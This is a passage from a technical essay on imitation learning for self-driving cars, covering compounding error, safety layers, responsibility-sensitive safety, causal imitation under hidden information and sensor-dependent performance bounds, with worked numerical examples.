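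*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the performance gap between a learned policy and its expert can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away on its own. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's steering is stable in its own world and unstable in the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world is real. Any smooth, simple policy that copies the recordings closely is therefore unstable in one of the two. In systems that are not stable to begin with, no method that uses only ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

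One way around this is *action chunking*, which is common in robotics. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries it out without looking again, so it can't react to its own small errors and amplify them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without any steering corrections. For systems that aren't, they add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include examples of recovery without further questions to the expert. A driving model that plans several seconds ahead benefits from chunking only to the extent that the car carries out each plan before making a new one, and in traffic that means reacting late to other road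 users.

Another option is to round each command, such as steering, to one of a fixed set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy responds smoothly to small changes.

Experiments on robot arms complicate the usual explanations of why chunking works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did at least as well as one that carried out whole chunks. The human operators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. If drivers are similar, even a car with perfect sensors would need a memory to have all the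 information the driver acted on.

These results concern worst cases in simplified systems, and none gives a figure for a car on a public road. They show that low error on held-out recordings is weak evidence of a small gap. A low ε measured while the car drives is stronger evidence, though in a simulator its reliability depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

### When other drivers do their worst

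The bounds so far treat other road users as part of a fixed environment. Another approach is to consider everything other drivers physically could do, without assuming anything about what they usually do. If the car can avoid a crash in all of those cases, its performance gap on crashes can't be positive, however good the human driver is. This argument requires no data about people, but it doesn't bound the gap on other outcomes, such as getting to the destination.

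The main tool is the *reachable set*, which contains every position another vehicle could occupy at a given moment. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 26 and 31.5 metres further on, and after two seconds between 44 and 66 metres. The range grows from 5.5 to 22 metres, so the reachable set soon covers much of the road as the prediction extends further ahead.

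The self-driving car therefore keeps a *fallback manoeuvre* ready, such as an emergency stop or a swerve into a free lane. An action counts as safe if, after taking it, the car still has some way of staying clear of every reachable set. Geiger and Straehle express this with a safety cost d(s), which is positive in a collision and negative when there is room to spare. The danger of action a in state s is

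w(s, a) = min over the car's later plans, max over the others' behaviour, max over later moments, of d

and the set of safe actions contains every a with w(s, a) ≤ 0. The min comes first, so the car needs a plan that works against everything the others might do.

Their method combines this set with imitation learning. At each step, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers first proposes an action, made up of an acceleration along the road and one across it. The method divides all possible accelerations into a grid of about 100 boxes and determines which boxes are safe by simulating the fallback manoeuvres against the reachable sets. Testing only a few manoeuvres may rule out some safe actions, but it never allows an unsafe one.

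A box contains infinitely many actions, so the method can't test each one. One version tests the centre of each box and uses a limit on how fast w can change. For example, if the centre has two metres to spare and the danger can rise by at most four metres for each 1 m/s² change in acceleration, every acceleration within 0.5 m/s² of the centre is safe. The other version tests only the corners, which is enough if w is convex. The motorway experiment described below doesn't strictly meet the conditions for the corner test, so only the first version has a full proof there.

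The proposed action then passes through the *safety layer*, which leaves it unchanged if it lies in a safe box and otherwise moves it to the corresponding point in the nearest safe box. The car also stores the last fallback manoeuvre that passed the test and carries it out if no box is safe at the next step. So if the car has at least one safe action at the start, it will have one at every later step.

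The guarantee depends on the car knowing where everything is and on nobody exceeding the assumed limits. The research code took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor to compute one set of safe actions, which is far too slow for a moving car. Geiger and Straehle expect that running more of the work in parallel would cut this time substantially.

### Training with the safety layer

Geiger and Straehle prove that adding the layer only after training the policy might make the car imitate the human much less well than training with the layer in place. Adding it afterwards would be simpler, and the car would be just as safe.

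In one example, a driver always keeps the same speed and the same distance from the car in front. The imitator almost always does the same, but at each step it accelerates with a small probability δ. Without a safety layer, it then gets too close to the car in front and drops back, as it has learned to do. A safety layer added after training blocks the approach, and the only safe action left is to move onto the hard shoulder. The imitator never went there in training and never learned to leave, so it stays there permanently.

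In this example, an ε of 0.001 before the layer is added corresponds to a δ of 0.00025, and the car spends an average of about 4.9 of 200 steps on the hard shoulder. If the policy trains with the layer in place and still achieves an ε of 0.001, the linear bound limits the gap to 0.4. In general, the gap for a layer added after training can grow as fast as εT², until it reaches a limit proportional to T. Neither car crashes, so the gap here measures only the failure to drive as the human does.

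Geiger and Straehle also prove an upper limit for the layer added afterwards:

4 ε T² c_max / ν

where ν is the smallest share of time that the human spends in any state they visit at all. With ε = 0.001, T = 200 and c_max = 1, this is at least 160 even if ν is 1. For any realistic ν it is far above 200, the most that a drive can cost, so it gives no useful guarantee. The example is more informative, because it shows that quadratic growth can really happen. The comparison does favour training with the layer in one respect, because it takes for granted that this training will reach the same small ε.

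### The motorway experiment

Geiger and Straehle tested the method on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They used about 1,500 vehicle tracks from one straight section and kept 300 for the test. In each test, the imitator replaced one recorded car while the others repeated their recorded movements. The displacement errors below are distances from the human's actual position, either averaged over four seconds or measured at the end of the four seconds. The ranges cover two designs of the underlying network and, for the full method, both ways of testing a box.

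| Method | Average displacement | Final displacement | Probability of crash or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 0.44–0.47 | 1.22–1.32 | 0.11–0.13 |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 0.48–0.53 | 1.35–1.50 | 0.11–0.22 |
| GAIL with a safety layer added afterwards | 0.59–0.60 | 1.72–1.78 | 0.00 |
| Safety layer in training and in use | 0.57–0.60 | 1.68–1.77 | 0.00 |

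The safety layer removed every crash but raised the average displacement error roughly 30% above that of plain GAIL. The penalty didn't reduce crashes, and one of the two network designs crashed more often with it, perhaps because the data set was small. Training with the layer gave barely better imitation than adding it afterwards. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case, and errors have little time to build up in four seconds.

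Zero crashes in 300 drives are by themselves consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 1%, so the proof is stronger evidence. But the proof applies to an easier problem than real traffic. Geiger and Straehle removed other vehicles from the simulation once they were behind the car, and left out situations that were already unsafe at the start. They explain that a car isn't to blame when another vehicle hits it from behind, and that most starting positions would be unsafe if the vehicles behind might crash into it on purpose.

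This makes emergency braking look safer than it is. In the earlier example of a van following so closely that braking causes a crash, the experiment would have deleted the van. A human driver who checks the mirror and brakes more gently could avoid a collision that the guarantee doesn't count. Leaving out unsafe starting positions also removes some of the most revealing driving for a comparison with people, because people often follow too closely and still usually avoid a crash.

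### Excessive caution and reasonable behaviour

The car that allowed for the hardest-braking vehicle in the world was safe but nearly useless, and the same objection applies to worst-case planning in general. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge the problem and note that human drivers often balance safety and usefulness surprisingly well. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, make a similar criticism of systems that override a learned policy whenever its action looks dangerous. They aim instead for a policy that does at least as well as a simple traffic model, even when its human teachers make mistakes. Their minimum standard is therefore the traffic model's performance rather than a human driver's.

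The best-known reply is to plan for the worst *reasonable* behaviour instead of the worst possible. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, turns ordinary rules of careful driving into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

v₀τ + ½aτ² + (v₀ + aτ)²/(2b) − v₁²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v₀ is the following car's speed and v₁ the speed of the car ahead. The follower may accelerate at up to a during its response time τ, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes no harder than B.

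Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with τ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 79 metres. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the distance would be 135 metres. If it could brake at no more than 6 m/s², 60 metres would be enough, the same as a two-second gap. The car's caution therefore depends largely on the assumed limits. Geiger and Straehle note that their method could use RSS to decide which actions are safe, and they already rely on a similar idea of blame when they remove vehicles behind the car.

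RSS makes the car more useful by giving a weaker guarantee. If everyone follows the rules, there are no collisions, and if someone breaks them, the car should at least not be to blame. A performance gap, however, includes every crash, whoever caused it. Attentive people often avoid crashes that would have been someone else's fault, for example by noticing that an approaching driver isn't going to stop at a red light. RSS requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, but a car that recognises the danger a second later than a person would may no longer be able to. Such a car could crash more often than a human driver without being to blame for any of the crashes.

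## When the driver knows something the car cannot sense

If the demonstrator acted on something the car cannot sense, part of the performance gap can remain however many recordings there are.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* with a choice between two actions, 0 and 1. In effect, someone tosses a fair coin, marked 0 and 1, that only the expert can see. An action earns 1 if it differs from the coin and nothing if it matches. The expert always picks the opposite of the coin and so always scores 1. The recordings contain the actions but not the coin, so they show an even mixture of 0s and 1s with no pattern. A learner that perfectly reproduces this mixture matches the coin half the time and scores 0.5 on average. A learner that ignores the recordings and always chooses the same action also averages 0.5. More recordings would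 confirm the even split more precisely but would not help the learner predict the next toss.

Noisy recordings are less of a problem than incomplete ones. Etesami and Geiger show that if engineers know how often a sensor misreads each thing it observes, they can often work out what the demonstrator was responding to, given enough data. If the recordings leave that information out, many solutions fit them, and more data of the same kind does not identify the right one.

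### What the recordings leave open

Suppose an engineer wants to know how well a car would do if it always took action a in situation s. The recordings answer this only for the encounters in which the human took a as well. These make up a share P(a | s) of the total, and their average outcome is E[Y | s, a]. In the other encounters the human did something else, possibly for a reason the recordings don't contain, and nobody knows what a would have led to. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the average outcome of always taking a is at least

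E[Y | s, a] P(a | s)

and at most

E[Y | s, a] P(a | s) + (1 − P(a | s))

Ruan and colleagues adapt this range from work the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Statisticians call the approach partial identification. When the data cannot determine a single value, they derive every value consistent with the data.

At the lower end of the range, any departure from what the human would have done scores 0, as if it had ended in a crash. This includes encounters where the human would have braked and the car carries on. At the upper end, every departure scores as if it had turned out perfectly.

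The width of the range is 1 − P(a | s), the probability that the human chose a different action. In the indicator scene, where the human brakes in 10% of encounters, the width is 0.1 for carrying on and 0.9 for braking. With 1,000 filmed encounters, the margin of error on that 10% is about two percentage points. A million encounters would reduce the margin to about 0.06 points but leave the widths at 0.1 and 0.9. The range for an action narrows to a single value only where the human always takes that action.

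### No guarantee of matching the human

Ruan and colleagues prove that when the driver has information the car cannot sense, the car cannot be guaranteed to match the human. For any recordings that meet their assumptions, some environment fits the recordings exactly, yet every policy available to the car does strictly worse there than the human, from every starting situation. An engineer with only the recordings cannot rule out that environment.

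The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and outcomes between 0 and 1. What happens next depends only on the present situation, the action, and a hidden influence that takes a fresh value at each step. That influence may affect the human's action, its outcome and the next situation. Every combination of these must have some chance of occurring, so the human must sometimes take each action in each situation. The car acts on the present situation alone, and its designers know nothing about the hidden influence beyond these assumptions.

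For a single decision the proof is short. Take the environment in which every departure from the human's choice earns nothing. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a | s), the two average outcomes are

human: Σ E[Y | s, a] P(a | s)

policy: Σ π(a | s) E[Y | s, a] P(a | s)

The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so with two or more actions they cannot all equal 1, and the policy's total must be smaller. In the earlier example with the tailgating van, a policy chosen after the environment was fixed could match the human. Choosing the policy then would not help here, because the same environment is worst for every policy.

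For longer drives, the proof works backwards from the last step. Hidden information can also affect where the car ends up, so in the worst environment the car reaches bad situations as often as the recordings allow. Suppose the next situation is worth either 0.8 or 0.2, and the human takes a certain action half the time, reaching the better situation in 80% of those cases. Using that 80% directly, the action's value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But the recordings show the action leading to the better situation in only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all cases, so its value could be as low as 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

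Ruan and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with two situations and two actions each, and the imitators scored below the expert in all of them.

### The indicator scene in numbers

To apply the range to the indicator scene, let an encounter score 1 if there is no crash and 0 if there is one. The demonstrator in the original scene never crashed, but the theorem requires every outcome to be possible. So suppose instead that the human crashes once in 100 encounters, whether or not they brake. Their average outcome is then 0.99 after either action.

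| Policy | Lowest possible average outcome | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.099 |
| Brakes at random in 10% of encounters | 0.1 × 0.099 + 0.9 × 0.891 = 0.812 | 0.178 |
| Always brakes | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0.891 |

The figure for never braking is realistic because the lead car in this scene pulls out whenever its light is on, so a car that never brakes would crash in those encounters. The figure for always braking is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every unnecessary use of the brakes ends in a crash. Never braking, which has the best guarantee, is therefore more dangerous in this scene than always braking, which has the worst. The recordings alone cannot correct the ranking because they contain no encounter in which the human braked with the light off.

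### The best guess of the human's action

A simple formula for a single decision follows from the published range. It is a derivation from that range, not one of Ruan and colleagues' own theorems. Since a policy's lowest possible outcome is a weighted average of the lower ends for its actions, the policy does best by always taking the action with the highest lower end. The smallest worst-case gap that any policy can achieve is then

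Σ E[Y | s, a] P(a | s) − max over a of E[Y | s, a] P(a | s)

If the human's average outcome is the same number m after every action, this simplifies to

m × (1 − max over a of P(a | s))

The quantity in brackets is the probability of guessing the human's action wrong from only what the car sees, when the guess is always the most common action. The smallest gap anyone can guarantee is therefore the human's average outcome multiplied by this probability, which is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the coin and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for the indicator scene. With many situations, the smallest guaranteed gap is the average of this product over all of them. An extra sensor can reduce the gap by making the human easier to predict.

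If a human is still at the wheel, the car might be able to use the human's intended actions as clues to what it cannot sense. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that observe an intended action before deciding what to do, and prove that the best policy with this information does at least as well as the best policy without it. In a driver-assistance system, a foot moving towards the brake might reveal that the human has noticed something the sensors missed, but a driverless taxi has no driver to observe.

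### When a guarantee can return

The impossibility theorem applies when the hidden information can affect both the reward for an action and the situation that follows. Ruan and colleagues show that a guarantee may be possible if the information affects only one of the two.

Suppose it affects only the rewards, so the recordings show correctly where each action leads. The policy then comes from a minimax program:

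ν = min over π, max over R, of Σ R(s, a) P(a | s) [ρ(s) − π(a | s) ρ_π(s)]

Here ρ(s) is the expected time the human spends in situation s, with later moments counting for less, and ρ_π(s) is the same for the policy. Recordings seldom include rewards, so R ranges over a set of rewards that the engineers consider possible. The weight P(a | s) gives the policy credit only for the share of encounters in which the human would have taken the same action. If ν is zero or less, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the human.

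For a single decision, ν cannot be zero or less unless nothing is at stake. Both drivers start in the same situations, so the bracket is never negative. On a longer drive, the policy can make up for missing information by taking roads where that information matters less. Suppose a driver takes a quiet road on half their trips and a busy road on the rest. On the quiet road they always drive the same way and earn 1. On the busy road they react to things the car cannot sense and earn 0.5, so their average is 0.75. If the engineers know these rewards, they can guarantee that a car that always takes the quiet road earns 1, whatever the driver was reacting to on the busy road.

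If the hidden information instead affects only where an action leads, the program becomes

ν = min over π, max over R and T, of Σ R(s, a) [P(a | s) ρ(s) − π(a | s) ρ_π(s; T)]

where T ranges over all the ways of moving between situations that fit the recordings. The inner step finds the worst places the car could end up, and the policy must do well even there. As before, the guarantee holds only if ν comes out at zero or less.

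The indicator scene fits this second description if a crash counts as a situation the car ends up in, rather than as a low reward for carrying on. The gap is still 0.099, because in the worst case a car that never brakes avoids a crash in only 89.1% of encounters, compared with 99% for the human.

Both programs build on a more general one in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The general program minimises the largest gap over every environment consistent with the recordings and with what the engineers know about causes and effects. Minimising the gap is easier when the demonstrator drives poorly. In one of the paper's examples, a driver who accelerates at random scores 0.5, while a learner given the general form of the reward scores 1 by responding to the traffic it can sense.

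Ruan and colleagues adapted GAIL for the case of hidden rewards by giving the policy more credit for imitating actions the human often took. In their driving simulation, the car sensed its speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them, and the policy used these to decide whether to accelerate or slow down. The demonstrator also knew whether the road was slippery. Over 100 test drives, the adapted method earned more reward than cloning or ordinary GAIL. The published comparison leaves out the demonstrator's score, so it doesn't show whether the policy matched the human. The assumption that slipperiness affects only the reward is also doubtful here, because ice changes where a braking car ends up.

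### When copying is still sound

Some hidden information does no harm. For example, a driver might slow down whenever the radio plays a favourite song. The recordings don't contain the song, but the song doesn't affect traffic, so a car that slows down equally often at random gets the same results.

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into an exact test. The engineer starts with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects, and erases the arrows that leave the human's action. The engineer then looks for a set Z of quantities the car can sense that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, a policy that copies P(a | z), the human's probability of each action given those quantities, reproduces the human's results. If none exists, the diagram alone is not enough to guarantee this. Bareinboim and colleagues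 still present this as the complete condition for cloning.

The indicator scene fails the test because the light affects both the human's braking and the lead car's movement, and positions and speeds don't block that connection. The song passes because it affects only the driver.

The test also shows that a car can do worse by using more of what it senses. Zhang and colleagues built an example from German motorway recordings in which the driver of a car on the left responds to both the brake lights ahead and the weather. The human being imitated responds to the lights but not to the weather, which also affects the outcome. The learner can see neither the lights nor the weather. If it uses the left-hand car's braking as a clue, it also reacts when that car brakes for the weather, which the human ignored. A policy that used only the speed of the vehicle in front reproduced the human's distribution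 of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 (zero is a perfect match). Adding the left-hand car's braking raised the distance to 0.2937.

Even when the diagram fails the test, a learner may still be able to match the expert, depending on the recorded probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which hidden information affects both action and outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate quantity that the recordings contain. On the road, this might be the distance to the car ahead one second later. From the recordings, they can calculate the effect of each action by itself. With one set of probabilities, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and a learner that took the same action every time would match it. With other probabilities and the same diagram, the expert always succeeds and no learner does better than 50%. The method wouldn't work in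 the indicator scene, because the light signals a movement that changes the distance directly.

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) shows that imitation may still be possible in cases that fail the general test if some arrows in the causal graph are known to disappear in certain contexts. For example, a lead car's indicator gives no information about lane changes on a single-lane road.

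Until recently, researchers had applied these methods mainly to short, simple tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested them on simulated robots navigating mazes. In one task, the expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. Methods that treated the compass as an ordinary input almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. Cloning only from the inputs that the causal diagram marked as safe reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but 71% in a large maze and 31% for a humanoid robot that needed more than 1,000 steps, because small errors still compounded. Two new methods that also learn from their own attempts averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks. These results depend on a correct causal diagram, which is much harder to draw for a city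 street than for a maze.

### Using the past as a clue

A car with a memory may be able to infer some of what it cannot sense. If the lead car has been edging towards the line for the past second, its indicator is probably on. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, develop a method that uses the past in this way and also removes a distortion that cloning would learn. They write the recorded action at time t as

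a_t = H(s_t, u_t) + n_t

where u_t is what the human knows and the learner doesn't, and n_t is a disturbance that the human didn't intend, such as a gust of wind that turns the car slightly.

A gust that lasts several steps affects both where the car is now and how it turns next. Cloning treats this correlation as part of the human's policy. To remove it, Shao and colleagues use an instrument, a quantity that influences the car's present situation but is unrelated to the present disturbance. If disturbances fade within k steps, everything that happened more than k steps ago qualifies. The algorithm first learns to predict the most recent k steps from the older history, then fits the policy to these predicted histories instead of the recorded ones. The predictions cannot reflect a gust that began after the older history ended, so the false correlation disappears.

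The resulting bound on the performance gap is

J(H) − J(π) ≤ T² (c ε ν + 2δ)

Here ε is the error left after fitting, and ν measures how weakly the older history predicts the present. The constant c depends on the distribution of the disturbances, and δ measures how much of the human's extra knowledge the whole history does not reveal. More data can reduce ε but not δ. If δ = 0.001, T = 200 and the reward per step is at most 1, the term 2δT² alone is 80 even with a perfect fit, compared with a maximum total reward of 200.

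Shao and colleagues explain that they avoid the impossibility theorem by making stronger assumptions. They assume that the disturbance adds to the intended action and fades within a known time. These assumptions make it possible to identify the best policy based on the history, but not to recover the hidden information. If the indicator light comes on before anything else changes, the history contains no trace of it, and the best estimate of the human's action is again the average, which is to brake gently every time.

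A policy that uses its own history must also avoid treating its past actions as evidence. In the recordings, a driver who has just started braking probably had a reason to. If the policy brakes at random, it may keep braking without any such reason because it treats its own action as a human driver's.

The method was tested on a ticket-pricing problem and three simulated robots, but not on driving. With 40 recorded runs of 500 steps, it came closer to the expert than cloning and two other alternatives did. Its advantage shrank as disturbances lasted longer. When they lasted 20 steps in the pricing problem, it did about as well as a method that did not try to infer what the expert knew.

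### Driving with a restricted view

Grislain and colleagues built IGDrivSim to study missing information in a realistic driving task. It replays human driving from six American cities, using only scenes in which the car's path crossed someone else's and excluding those in which the car was nearly stationary. The researchers restricted what the policy could see, although the recorded driver had seen the road normally. They tested the full view, the circle of four metres, and four other restrictions. The table shows the effect of supplementing imitation with the simple penalty for colliding or leaving the road.

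| Restriction | Scenes with a collision: cloning, then with penalty | Scenes with a road departure: cloning, then with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sees six metres in every direction | 23.5%, 22.7% | 5.7%, 4.5% |
| Sees four metres within a 120° cone | 25.2%, 24.7% | 8.3%, 7.0% |
| Own position uncertain by about three metres | 22.3%, 20.9% | 8.7%, 7.3% |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0%, 21.7% | 8.0%, 6.9% |

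The cone, the narrowest view, is the most informative case. Its differences in the table are not statistically significant, but the share of time the car spent overlapping another vehicle fell clearly, from 5.7% to 3.7%. The policy also moved further from the human's path, while in the other cases where the penalty clearly changed that distance, it brought the car closer. With the cone, then, the car became safer by driving less like the human. Grislain and colleagues noticed that policies trained with the penalty braked hard when something entered the car's view, whereas the human drivers had seen it earlier and slowed down smoothly. As in the fog example, the recordings contained no such hard braking to copy.

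The benchmark is less useful for measuring how much harm the missing information does. Cloned policies collided almost as often with the full view as with a restricted one, so most of the failures must have other causes. Those with a six-metre view left the road less often than those with the full view. Adding the penalty improved on cloning, which shows that a better policy was available for each view, but not how much better the best one would be.

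Another approach is to change the demonstrator. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this in the driving simulator CARLA, where the demonstrator is usually a program with perfect knowledge of its surroundings. The modified demonstrator ignored road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, slowed down in darkness and heavy rain, and left more room when turning across oncoming traffic. The demonstrator's own score stayed the same. A learner with the same network and amount of data improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones.

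This fits the formula for a single decision, because a demonstrator that uses only what the learner can sense is easier to predict. But the changes also made the demonstrator more cautious, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Engineers would find it harder to limit what a human driver sees and hears, but they could ask people to drive using only the car's camera images.

### Knowledge or habit

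People also vary their driving for reasons unrelated to what the car cannot sense. They get bored, change their minds, or choose between two equally good lanes. The bound treats all of this variation as if it came from knowledge the car lacks. If a driver picks the left or right lane at random and does equally well in both, with an average outcome of 0.99, the smallest gap anyone can guarantee is 0.495, even though a car could match the driver exactly by using either lane.

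Dividing the actions more finely makes this worse. If a driver's steering is spread evenly over 100 angles, the best guess is wrong 99% of the time, and the bound on the gap rises to 0.98. With continuous steering, the bound reaches 0.99, which is the human's entire average outcome, so it guarantees nothing. The unmodified bound is therefore almost useless as a safety figure for real driving.

Engineers can narrow the worst-case gap by assuming that departures from the human's choice are not always disastrous. The assumptions in the table below concern encounters in which the car acts differently than the human would have.

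| Assumption | Gap if the car never brakes | Gap if it always brakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | 0.891 |
| Unnecessary braking causes a crash at most 2% of the time | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| Any departure causes a crash at most 2% of the time | 0.001 | 0.009 |

One modest assumption about braking reverses the ranking and makes always braking the safer choice. If departures of either kind are nearly harmless, both gaps almost disappear. The recordings fit all three rows equally well because they don't show what would have happened if the human had acted differently.

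The drone's film, for example, also fits a mistaken explanation that a simulator might adopt: the lead car changes lanes only when the car behind makes room. A car that never brakes would be safe if that explanation were true, but the same car would crash in one encounter in ten if the light explains both cars' movements. Choosing between the explanations requires other evidence, such as a test-track trial in which the car behind deliberately keeps going, or measurements of what drivers notice.

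Some assumptions are partly testable. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that recordings generally cannot confirm how long a disturbance lasts, although statistical tests can sometimes show that an assumed length is wrong. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, develop such a test for cases such as a tired or distracted driver, whose condition may affect many actions in a row. They use a past situation as the instrument to estimate the human's policy, subtract the estimate from the recorded actions, and check whether what remains is unrelated to that past situation. If it isn't, the instrument is invalid. But they also prove that when all relationships are linear and all the noise follows a bell curve, every candidate passes, valid or not. A pass is therefore evidence only if there is already reason to think that the noise does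 not follow a bell curve.

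## How much an added sensor can shrink the bound

In the indicator scene, the smallest performance gap we can guarantee from the drone's footage is 0.099. This is the human's average outcome, 0.99, multiplied by the 10% chance of guessing their action wrong. A new sensor lowers this number if it makes the human's action easier to predict.

Suppose engineers build a detector that reports whether the lead car's indicator light is on. It is right 95% of the time, whether the light is on or off. They fit one to the drone and another to the self-driving car. In 1,000 encounters, the drone's recording would then look like this:

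| Detector reading | Human brakes | Human carries on |
|---|---|---|
| On | 95 | 45 |
| Off | 5 | 855 |

The best guess is that the human brakes when the reading is "on" and keeps driving when it is "off". This guess is wrong 50 times in 1,000. If the human's average outcome is 0.99 in all four groups, the upper bound on the gap therefore falls to 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. This bound is still pessimistic because it treats all 45 cases of needless braking as crashes. If needless braking is harmless, the car does worse than the human only in the five encounters where the detector misses the light, and the gap is about 0.005.

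A detector that is right 85% of the time wouldn't lower the guaranteed gap. When it reads "on", the human brakes in 85 encounters and carries on in 135. The reading is useful because it raises the chance of braking from 10% to 39%, but the best guess is still that the human carries on. In this scene, a detector must be right more than 90% of the time to improve the guarantee. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, similarly distinguish uncertainty from its effect on decisions. Even slight uncertainty can matter a lot when it decides between two actions, but if every possibility calls for nearly the same action, great uncertainty may not matter.

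### Better recordings or a better car

The example put the detector in two places at once. Etesami and Geiger treat the two separately. They write Y_D for what the demonstrator perceived, Y_S for what the recording sensors captured and Y_T for what the self-driving car senses, and they consider three cases:

- The car senses what the demonstrator did, but the recording doesn't contain all of it. For example, the car has a camera that can see indicator lights, but its training data come from a drone that can't.
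- The recording contains everything the demonstrator perceived, but the car senses something different. For example, the test cars carry microphones and the production model doesn't.
- All three may differ. The original indicator scene belongs here, because both the drone and the car miss a light that the human saw.

Etesami and Geiger propose a policy for each case, but they derive bounds only for the first two.

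The bounds use four quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain something is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

For a light that is on in 10% of encounters, the entropy is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or 0.325 nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). *Conditional entropy*, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. For the light, given the 95% detector's reading, it is 0.119 nats.

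*Mutual information* is the difference between the two entropies, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), so the detector provides about 0.21 nats of information about the light. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is how much X and Y reveal about each other once Z is known.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

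D(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and infinite when some outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q. It usually differs from D(Q ‖ P).

### What a better recording adds

When the car can sense what the human did but the recording can't, Etesami and Geiger suggest an averaging policy. For whatever the car perceives, it works out what the recording would probably have shown, and averages the human's recorded behaviour over those possibilities:

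π(a | y) = Σ p(a | Y_S = y′) p(Y_S = y′ | Y_D = y)

where the sum runs over all possible recordings y′. They prove that this policy's divergence from the human is limited by what the recording leaves out:

D(human ‖ π) ≤ I(A; Y_D | Y_S) ≤ H(Y_D | Y_S)

The middle quantity is the information about the human's action A that their perceptions add to the recording. The last is all the information in the human's perceptions that the recording doesn't determine, whether or not it affected their driving. In the indicator scene both are 0.325 nats, because only the light is missing from the recording and the human always obeys it. Suppose the drone also can't detect which of four equally common colours the lead car is. The last quantity then rises by ln 4, to about 1.7 nats, but the middle one stays at 0.325 because the colour doesn't affect the human's driving. The last quantity gives a looser bound,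 but it can be calculated without knowing how the human responds to what they perceive.

Without a detector on the drone, the averaging policy brakes in 10% of encounters whether the light is on or off, even though the car can see the light. Adding the 95% detector to the drone lowers the bound from 0.325 to 0.119 nats. The policy then brakes in 64% of encounters when the light is on and 4% when it is off.

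Engineers can do better still if they know the detector's error rates. Let x be the share of encounters in which the light is on and the human brakes, and y the share in which it is off and they brake. The recorded shares of braking with each reading give two equations:

0.095 = 0.95x + 0.05y

0.005 = 0.05x + 0.95y

The solution is x = 0.1 and y = 0. Applying the same reasoning to the readings alone shows that the light is on in 10% of encounters, so the human brakes exactly when it is on. The drone's noisy detector is therefore enough to recover the human's rule exactly, and a car that can see the light can follow it. This works only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to what the human does. Etesami and Geiger tested both kinds of method on real motorway recordings with artificial sensor noise, predicting how a following car responds to the car ahead. The exact method's results varied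 more from sample to sample, and it beat averaging only when the samples were long enough.

Errors in a recording average out over thousands of encounters, but errors from a noisy detector on the car don't, because the car has to act on its current reading. If the detector misses the light, the car can't respond to it, however well the policy has learned what the light means.

### What a better on-board sensor adds

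Suppose now that the recording contains the light and only the car's sensors fall short. The policy that Etesami and Geiger propose takes a weighted geometric mean of the human's probabilities for each action, over everything the human might have perceived:

π(a | y_T) ∝ exp( Σ p(y_S | y_T) ln p(a | y_S) )

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The bound on this policy's divergence from the human is

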